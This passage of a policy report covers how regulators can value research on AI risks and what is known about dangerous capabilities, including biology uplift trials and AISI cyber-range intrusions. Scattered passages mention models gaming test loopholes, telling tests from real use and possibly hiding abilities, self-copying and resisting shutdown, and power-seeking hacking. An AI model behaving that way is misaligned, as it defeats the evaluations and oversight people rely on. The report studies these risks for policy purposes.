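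Both are better than the 14.4 from adopting testing and disclosure permanently without doing the study. The government can regulate while the study is under way. Having no duty during the study adds 1.12 to the expected loss, and even requiring approval during that year, for a total of 9.92, would be better than having no duty. The gap widens as the study takes longer. If the study took more than about 2.6 years with no duty in place, the government would do better to skip it and adopt testing and disclosure at once.

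This ranking reverses if the first rule would be permanent because legislators would never reopen it. Adopting testing and disclosure now would then have an expected loss of 14.4, while waiting a year without a duty would still have one of 10.72, so the government should wait. This is the form of the evidence dilemma that worries people who fear early rules will become entrenched. The danger may also be irreversible. A developer might publish dangerous weights during the year without a duty. If that raised the first year's loss when the help is large from 20 to more than 38.4, the expected loss from waiting would exceed 14.4, and the government should adopt testing and disclosure immediately even if it could never change the rule. Anyone who invokes irreversibility should therefore specify which mistake would be hard to undo and how much that would add to the loss.

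Health services face a similar choice with new treatments. According to Fenwick and colleagues, adopting a treatment too early can waste money on a practice that is difficult to stop, and it weakens the incentive to study the treatment, but waiting may deny patients something that works. A health service can compromise by paying for the treatment generally while research continues, or by paying only for patients who take part in the research. The second option makes more sense when general adoption would mean buying equipment or buildings that the service could not resell. *Assessing the potential of HTA to inform resource allocation decisions*, a paper on health policy in Malawi, notes that value-of-information analysis can indicate whether research should come before adoption or alongside it. For AI, a rough equivalent of the second option would be to let only approved researchers use a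 model until the study's results were available.

An answer also loses value when it goes out of date. With testing and disclosure as the interim rule, the study in the example is worth 1.2 for each year its result guides the government, or 4.8 over four years. If new models made the result obsolete after two years, and the government then went back to testing and disclosure, the study would be worth 2.4. Fenwick and colleagues warn that such estimates can be highly sensitive to this time horizon, and that published health studies often choose 10 to 20 years without clear justification. Few findings about a particular AI model are likely to last that long.

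### How health economists use the method

Health economics has the most experience of applying these ideas to public decisions. *Economic evaluation of surgical insertion of ventilation tubes*, a study of ear surgery for children, describes the method as well integrated into the United Kingdom's Health Technology Assessment Programme, which funds research on treatments for the National Health Service. ISPOR (2020), the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, announced two reports on good practice, one by Fenwick and colleagues and one by Rothery and colleagues.

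The guidance sets out the work in an order that saves effort:

1. Calculate the value of perfect information about everything, and stop if it is less than research would cost.
2. Find the particular unknowns, or groups of unknowns, that account for most of that value.
3. Estimate the value of specific studies of those unknowns, with different sizes and lengths.
4. Subtract the cost of each study and choose the one with the greatest net benefit. If none has a positive net benefit, treat the present evidence as sufficient.

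An example from Fenwick and colleagues illustrates the first step. They compare three treatments across five equally likely versions of the truth. The treatment that is best on average is the wrong choice in three of the five, but choosing it loses an average of only 2 units of health per patient, because the alternatives are not much better. That loss adds up across many patients. With 100 patients a year for five years, and each year of healthy life valued at 50,000 dollars, perfect information would be worth about 47 million dollars. The value of an answer about AI would likewise grow with the number of people the rule affects.

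Value of information analysis has official uses, but Fenwick and colleagues acknowledge that its uptake in real decisions remains limited, partly because people see it as complex and hard to interpret. Many analyses also stop before valuing a specific research design. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review, found no study that had done so. But Minelli and Baio (2015) point out in *Value of Information* that funders mostly set research priorities by seeking consensus among experts and other interested parties, a process that tends to lack transparency and may give special interests undue influence. With a loss table, outsiders can at least see which number they disagree with.

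### Limits of the calculation

Some of the numbers in a loss table are value judgements. Suppose a community near a likely target gives twice as much weight as the government to every loss in the "large help" column. The expected loss from testing and disclosure becomes 26.4 and that from approval becomes 20, so the community prefers approval. The switching point for approval falls from 23% to 13%. This disagreement is a case of ambiguity, so studying the models will not settle it. A regulator should calculate the switching points separately for each group's view of the losses and check whether one option is best for every group.

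The inputs may also be guesses. An expected loss of 14.4 is no more reliable than the 20% and the 60 used to calculate it. Switching points make this less of a problem because they show officials how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the choice. In the example, the 20% is only three percentage points below the point at which approval becomes best, so a small underestimate could make testing and disclosure the wrong choice. If the estimate were 12%, the government could be more confident in the same choice.

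Fenwick and colleagues explain that an analyst who omits an unknown for lack of data is in effect treating it as known with certainty, when it is exactly the kind of unknown that needs a wide range. Similarly, Rothery and colleagues say that an analyst who ignores doubts about a model's structure is assuming that the model is perfect. For example, if an analyst values a biology study by assuming that laboratory results carry over to real life, the study will look more useful than it is.

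The method's most serious limit is that it leaves out possibilities nobody has listed. For example, the table has no column for the possibility that the main danger is AI helping trained biologists rather than novices, so the calculation would assign no value to a study for the chance that it might reveal this. Fenwick and colleagues accept that no assessment can include unknown unknowns, and they recommend building the models with more imagination rather than giving up on them. A low value of information therefore means that an answer is unlikely to change the choice among the listed options, given the listed states. It doesn't show that either list is complete. *Developing the research roadmap together*, a report on priorities in childhood cancer surgery, points out that the method also doesn't directly generate research questions. The project teams considered it critical to involve patients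 and other affected people in finding topics, and then used systematic reviews to identify what was already known.

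## How to find the unknowns that matter

A loss table is useful only once somebody has thought of the questions to put in it. Several methods can produce candidate questions, but each misses some, so a regulator should combine at least two with different starting points.

### Where to look for questions

The easiest way to find unknowns is to read the lists of open questions that researchers publish. The United Nations panel listed the subjects on which it could not draw a confident conclusion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds others, such as how well laboratory tests of AI models predict harm in the real world. These lists keep a regulator from overlooking a well-known gap. But researchers write them mainly for other researchers, and seldom say which rule an answer would affect or when a regulator would need it. If Ravetz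 is right that scientists choose problems they can solve, the lists will also omit important questions that seem impossible to answer.

*Artificial Canaries*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes drawing a map instead. Experts name the milestones that might lead to a major development in AI, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would help bring about. Reaching a milestone with many outgoing arrows would bring many other developments closer, so the paper calls it a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Regulators can watch a few canaries more easily than the whole field. Any arrow the experts dispute is a candidate question. However, the map shows only the routes its makers thought of, and the canaries may give no warning if AI gains an ability by another route.

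Risk models start from a harm. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to the damage, and estimating how likely and how severe each step is. Engineers have standard tools for laying out the steps, such as the fault tree, which begins with an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital, the steps might be that someone wants to attack it, that a model helps despite its safeguards, that the attack gets past the hospital's defences, and that staff cannot restore the systems quickly. Each step is an unknown, and testing the model's hacking skill resolves only part of one. This is why Touzet and colleagues object to published risk estimates that mostly measure what models can do. They regard a capability score as an input to a risk model, which should produce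 an estimate of harm.

A risk model can also help identify unknowns about how the steps depend on each other. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same attacks, one in ten does. A regulator who assessed the safeguards separately might never ask which is the case. Risk models are less helpful for slow harms, such as dependence on chatbots, where it is hard to say which event started the chain.

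### Writing stories and pricing them

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are after harms that nobody has yet described. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their procedure is meant to move events out of the last group before they happen:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who does what and in which order.
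2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur.
4. The agency combines the results into a new estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

The model for this is terrorism insurance in the United States, where a government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. One request described a kind of attack that had never happened in any city, a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

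The questions come from the details of the story. In one story by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. The writer has to decide whether the AI system would comply, how the terrorist would get into a laboratory, and how soon the authorities would close the subway. Some of these questions suggest rules that have nothing to do with AI, such as tighter control of laboratories. Carpenter and colleagues also want the stories to include points where a different action would have prevented the disaster, which gives a regulator more options to compare.

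The recommended procedure keeps the writers and the underwriters independent, so that nobody judges the plausibility of their own plot. But underwriters have no insurance claims from AI catastrophes to work from, so their first estimates would probably be rough. The argument for the procedure relies on a mathematical model that assumes nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it. Real agencies do forget, which is a reason to keep a written register of imagined events.

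### An experiment with expert interviews

Another method is to ask experts directly. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a structured way of doing this in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or on threats to human survival and three "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events over a year or two, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this figure, and gave the new figure for each. The researchers call the resulting diagram a conditional tree. Institute staff turned the answers into 75 questions, worded precisely enough that someone could later say whether the event had happened.

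Eight superforecasters then judged the questions. A careful answer took about 20 minutes, and the full set would have taken 25 hours, so the forecasters first spent about a minute on each question and the institute drew up a shortlist. They then carefully answered 13 of the interview questions and ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

The score for each question is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove, on average. A question whose answer revealed for certain whether extinction would happen would score 100%, and one that left the forecast unchanged would score zero. Uncertainty here is Shannon's measure, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is one half. If U is extinction and C is the event in the question, then

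score = 1 − [P(C) H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) H(P(U|not C))] / H(P(U))

where P(U|C) is the probability of extinction if the event happens. One forecaster, for example, put extinction at 0.1% and gave an event a 0.5% chance, but would raise extinction to 10% if the event happened. If it did not happen, extinction would fall to about 0.05%. The score is 25%, because half of this forecaster's fear of extinction was concentrated in that one unlikely event.

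Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in 40). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). These were the best interview questions, with the best popular one for comparison:

| Event | Date | Average score |
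|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill over a million people, which no human intended, and experts find the world's response ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting certain housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
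| Best popular question: success in "superalignment", the effort to make superhuman AI safe | 2030 | 0.28% |

The best question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty, and we may not learn its answer until 2050. Its score also depends on one person's strong opinion, as does the runner-up's score of 3.55%. One forecaster scored the runner-up at 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Leaving out that 25% score would reduce the overall advantage of the interview questions from nine times to roughly six.

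The comparison also favours the interviews because the same eight forecasters had helped choose the shortlist, mostly from questions that did well in the first round, while the popular questions qualified by their number of users. As a check, the institute included two questions drawn at random from the low scorers. They scored 0.26% and 0.02%, about the same as the popular questions. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for interviewing experts and then filtering the resulting questions, but weak evidence for interviews alone.

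McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, four to six of whom answered each question. These experts found the questions for 2050 and 2070 far more informative (an average score of 5.9%) than those for 2030 (0.63%). The evidence they would find most useful may therefore arrive decades after a regulator's rule is due.

The method is expensive. It took more than 20 interviews, a team of question writers and several rounds of forecasting. The experts were also much keener to suggest questions than to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews, with one or two questions from each, and think language models could do some of the work. They would keep the full process for especially important topics. A regulator who borrowed questions from forecasting websites would save money but find less about harm, which accounted for 7% of the topic labels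 there and 20% in the interview set.

### Why two camps want different evidence

The eight forecasters all thought extinction by 2100 very unlikely, so their scores show what would inform sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the same institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

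They had to find events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

Neither side persuaded the other. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of those six attributed this to growing political attention to AI. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap.

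The strongest shared question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs, this question would do most to reduce their disagreement.

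Even so, the answer would not reduce the disagreement by much. In a typical pair, the sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, both estimates would rise, but the concerned participant's would rise more, leaving them about 30 percentage points apart. If METR did not find them, the estimates would be about 19 points apart. Both participants thought METR was more likely not to find them, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point, or 5%, mostly because the concerned participant would lower their estimate.

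Otherwise the two groups had little in common. Many sceptics doubted extinction because it is so hard to kill everyone, so they would learn a lot from progress in lethal technologies. They distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems actually doing dangerous things. The concerned group gave more weight to theory. Even an agreed solution in principle to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would greatly reassure them, but it would not change the median sceptic's estimate at all.

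Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Before paying for a study, a regulator should therefore ask both groups what they would accept as evidence, because the result may otherwise convince only the people who designed it.

However, the rankings are fragile. The institute asked the concerned group twice about a pair of AI disasters, the second worse than the first. In the ten-minute version, the group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if both disasters occurred was 37%, well above its usual figure. In the one-hour version it was 17%, which would make the disasters evidence of lower risk. People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that concerned participants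 seldom expected new policies to affect their estimates much, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of new policies.

### Questions that events have overtaken

One of the 33 short questions asked whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030, from a list that included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, in November 2026, so the answer is yes. By their own forecasts, this should not change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe much. The sceptics expected to put that risk at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group expected to put it at 20% and about 24%.

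An older forecast was no more accurate. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

A third question, which is harder to resolve, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least 10 million dollars after it showed "power-seeking behavior", such as hacking or evading its developers' control. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. This would count only if a temporary pause is an attempt to disable a system and the model's behavior was power-seeking. A regulator who ties a rule to an event like this needs to define both terms in advance.

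The shared question about METR still appears to be open. In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, mainly because their abilities were still limited. This means a list of unknowns drawn up in 2023 was partly out of date within four years, so a regulator should recheck its own list whenever a major new model appears.

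### From changing beliefs to changing decisions

A more basic problem with using these studies to set a regulator's priorities is that they measure how much an answer would change people's beliefs about extinction or collapse, and an answer can do that without changing any policy. If the switching point for requiring approval were a 5% chance of extinction, news that raised a government's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, would leave the rule unchanged, while news that raised it from 4% to 6% would change it. So even if the final outcome matters to policy, the events that predict it don't have to matter in proportion to how well they predict it, though McCaslin and colleagues suggest they must. Howard's complaint about Shannon's measure also applies to these studies' scores, which take no account of consequences.

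One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration similarly thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were much too high. The two groups' median estimates for a disaster on that scale were 1% and 32%, so someone who shares the sceptic's view could regard most of the groups' dispute as irrelevant to policy.

A question can also matter to policy even if its answer would not change people's beliefs. The median member of each group said their estimate would stay the same if the United States began requiring AI systems to be tested before release. This does not show that testing is pointless. These were ten-minute forecasts, and participants mostly treated events as signs of what else had happened. A testing law might make AI safer, but passing one might also mean that AI had become alarming enough to force legislators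 to act. Testing could also prevent many harms that fall far short of extinction.

A regulator can turn a question about beliefs, such as the one about METR, into a question about a decision. It starts with a choice it faces, such as whether to require incident reporting or approval before release for AI agents with internet access. It then asks about the losses expected under each option instead of about extinction. Finally, it narrows the question from any leading model before 2031 to the agents developers plan to release next year, and sets a date before the decision is due.

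Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expected loss is 80 under reporting and 30 under approval if the agents can copy themselves and resist shutdown, and 0 and 5 if they cannot. If p is the probability that they can, the two options have the same expected loss when 80p = 30p + 5(1 − p), which gives a switching point of about 9%. Suppose also that the sceptics put p at 1% and the concerned group at 25%, which were their median forecasts for the original question. The sceptics would then choose reporting and the concerned group approval.

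Suppose a test detects the abilities 80% of the time when they exist and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when they don't. A positive result would raise the sceptics' estimate from 1% to about 14%, so they too would support approval, while a negative result would lower the concerned group's estimate from 25% to about 7%, so they too would support reporting. In either case the groups would agree on the rule while still disagreeing about extinction. This agreement depends on the assumed losses. If the sceptics thought the harm would be half as great under either option, they would support approval only above about 17%, and would want more evidence than one positive test.

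Interviewers can save themselves this conversion by asking experts which finding would change their advice about a particular rule.

### Keeping a register

The regulator should record the results in a register, with one entry for each question that could change a decision. It should also keep the questions it rejects, with the reasons, because a new option or a new model might make them relevant. Each entry needs a named owner, or the study may never begin. An entry for the example above might read:

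| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the AI agents that developers plan to release next year copy themselves to outside computers, obtain the resources to keep running, and resist being shut down? |
| Option affected | Incident reporting alone, or approval before release, for agents with internet access |
| Switching point | Approval is best above 9%, or above 17% for those who expect half the harm |
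| Method | Independent tests in a realistic but isolated network, able to detect the abilities at least 80% of the time with no more than 5% false alarms |
| Date | Result by 1 June 2027, for a decision on 1 September 2027 |
| Owner | The regulator's head of model testing, who commissions the tests and reports the result |

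## Unknowns about dangerous capabilities

Many entries in a regulator's register will probably concern dangerous capabilities, abilities that could do great harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. How much the regulator must know about such an ability depends on the rule. A disclosure duty needs little prior evidence, but an approval scheme needs tests that can tell dangerous models from safe ones, or it will hold back harmless models and let harmful ones through. Before limiting open weights, the regulator needs to know how much people could do with the published model that they cannot do already.

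"Is this model dangerous?" therefore combines four questions:

1. What can the model do in a test?
2. Did the test draw out the model's full ability?
3. How much does the model add to what people could already do?
4. Does that addition lead to real harm?

A worrying answer to one of these questions does not imply a worrying answer to the next. For example, a model might answer difficult virology questions correctly, but a beginner might not know what to ask it or might learn as much from a textbook. Even a beginner who learned a lot from the model might not want to hurt anyone.

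### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap between a model's test results and its performance in use can run in either direction.

Some test scores are too high. If the questions resemble a model's training data, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, which raises their scores without showing the skill being tested. Many tests also consist of tasks that are shorter and tidier than much real work.

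Other scores are too low. Testers may give a model too little time or poor software tools, and users may later find better ways to work with it. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that does so may perform differently in the test, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. (Whether models would hide abilities unprompted is a question about their behaviour.)

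Success in a fair test is therefore more informative than failure, because a model that fails to break into a network might have succeeded with more time or better tools. An approval scheme that makes developers prove a model *cannot* do something requires the kind of evidence that is hardest to produce. A regulator can make failures more informative by requiring developers to report how long the model worked, what tools it had and whether its safeguards were off. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends testing throughout a system's life, which would catch some abilities that users discover after release. By its count, 11 jurisdictions have followed Britain and the United States in setting up public bodies to test AI models.

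### Biology tests and the safeguards of 2025

AI companies can no longer argue, as they could until 2025, that their models would be of little help to someone making a weapon because the models do worse than experts on biology tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

A high score meant that the tests could no longer rule out a novice using the model to do something new, but it did not prove that a novice could. The obvious alternative, a trial with real people in a real laboratory, was too slow. METR notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The first large trial took eight weeks to run, after long preparation, and occupied a team of four for over a year. It cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was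 under way.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 without waiting for proof of danger. The reasoning resembles the calculation of a switching point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the burden of safeguards, in engineering work and wrongly refused questions, is 1 unit, and that they would avert a loss of 50 units if the model could help novices make a weapon. The safeguards are then worth adding whenever the probability of such help is above 2%. A company therefore needs strong evidence that the model can't give such help before it can justify leaving the safeguards off. If the precautions prove unnecessary, the company can relax them, as long as it has not released the model's weights.

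### A laboratory trial with novices

Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps beginners, and their results differed greatly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done entirely on a computer. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "uplift" is the improvement it gives its users.) Novices with AI beat novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of tasks, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate overall as the internet group.

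Even so, the novices often did worse than the models working alone, because their answers left out much of the information the models could provide. On 322 virology questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone attempted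 five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, without being taught how. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first success rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or anything in between.

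Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest sign of benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit, but the analysis deserves less trust than one planned in advance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

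### What the null result can settle

The trial counts against the most alarming possibility, at least for the models of mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would imply if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that finding with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Fivefold uplift is well outside the range that Hong and colleagues found. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result.

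The trial provides much weaker evidence about smaller effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A regulator can calculate how such a result should affect its decision. The government in the earlier invented example put the probability of "large" help at 20% and would drop all duties only below about 7%. If "large" means a doubling of the odds, and the trial would raise a false alarm 5% of the time, a null result lowers the probability to about 14%, so the government should keep its testing duty. If "large" means a tripling, the same trial and result lower the probability to just under 7%, and the government could drop the duty. Because the same result can justify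 keeping or dropping the duty, a regulator should decide how much help would be dangerous before it sees the data.

That calculation also assumes that the result still applies, although no model in the trial is newer than August 2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks to find out where they had gone wrong. One task began with planning done entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group planned correctly but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had entered the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

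The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the null result is weaker evidence that current models are safe. Their finding doesn't show that current models are dangerous, because the people with faulty plans might have failed at the practical stage anyway.

Biologists disagree about how much protection practical difficulty offers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Hindustan Times is more cautious, noting that nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why an experiment failed and fix it. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than continuing this argument. METR suggests running such trials about twice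 a year and notes that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward.

The trial also leaves out several steps that a novice would have to complete to carry out an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, which made the work easier than it would be for a criminal. But a criminal could take longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the participants were not allowed to do. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

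Trials with novices also don't measure how much AI helps people with some training, who are closer to being able to make a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. According to R&D World, Anthropic considers its Fable 5.1 model capable of making it easier for someone with a basic technical background to make biological or chemical weapons. The company diverts flagged biology questions to another model and gives selected organisations access to a less restricted version. Laboratory trials with trained people would be harder to run than trials with novices, since METR expects experts to be harder to recruit and success at original research to be harder to define.

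### Tests of hacking ability

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a model can attack a simulated network without a human doing physical work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds such networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts.

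AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on a much harder range. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive research, and its designers did not plant a way in. The models were told only to take control of the research part of the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

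Chance cannot explain these results. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The doubts are about how far the result applies to other networks, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- The network had automated protection but no active defenders, whether human or AI, to notice an attack and respond.
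- The models' safeguards against hacking were off, unlike those of the versions on public sale.
- An error in the set-up gave the models extra starting access. They could reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no login details.
- One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked any security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

All of these made the task easier than an attack by a member of the public on a well-run company. But AISI describes the results as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might improve them. The models did original security research to get through the range, something AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

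AI models are less successful against real software. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

Test conditions matter when a rule or company policy depends on a threshold. A model can reach OpenAI's "critical" level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. OpenAI announced before Astra's release that it could not rule this level out. Someone could reasonably argue that Zero Energy meets the definition, or that a network with nobody watching it is not a hardened target. A regulator that adopts a similar threshold should state whether the test network must have active defenders, where the model starts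 and how much it may spend.

### Attacks in the real world

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their networks, said in November 2026 that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using autonomous tools that security staff normally use to test their own networks. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, these tools look for systems exposed to the internet and rapidly try weak passwords, and some attacks led to intrusions and disruption. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before, but did not exploit new flaws. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the attacks ran on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers.

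In Zero Energy, AISI showed that the best closed models can find new ways into a well-defended network, while the NCSC described criminals with weaker models who got in through security gaps their victims had left open.

The share of recorded software flaws that attackers exploit can stay steady while the number they exploit rises. In a hypothetical example, if researchers recorded 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploited 1% of each year's flaws, the number exploited would double from 500 to 1,000. Such figures also leave out attacks that use weak passwords, which were prominent in the NCSC's account.

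Incident counts do not isolate the effect of AI. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That year ended just before the rise that the NCSC described in November. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, and criminals can use all four with or without AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that investigators often see no trace of AI in the records of an attack, and the firm suspects that there are more AI-assisted attacks than any security company can prove.

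It is now largely settled that leading models can break into a hardened network without human help, at least when nobody is defending it. It is not known how often they could beat an alert security team, or how much of the harm from real attacks would not have happened without AI. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, but warned against treating the test as proof that they could do so reliably.

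A regulator can act before settling all of this. If most intruders use old weaknesses, requiring organisations to fix them would reduce harm whether or not AI is responsible. That requirement is worth considering alongside rules for AI developers.

### Marginal risk and open weights

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds, given what people can already do. It matters especially for open weights, because publishing a dangerous model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already free to download.

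The answer depends on what AI is compared with. Hong and colleagues compared it with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, in a trial that asked novices to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and found nothing statistically significant, so it is weak evidence either way.

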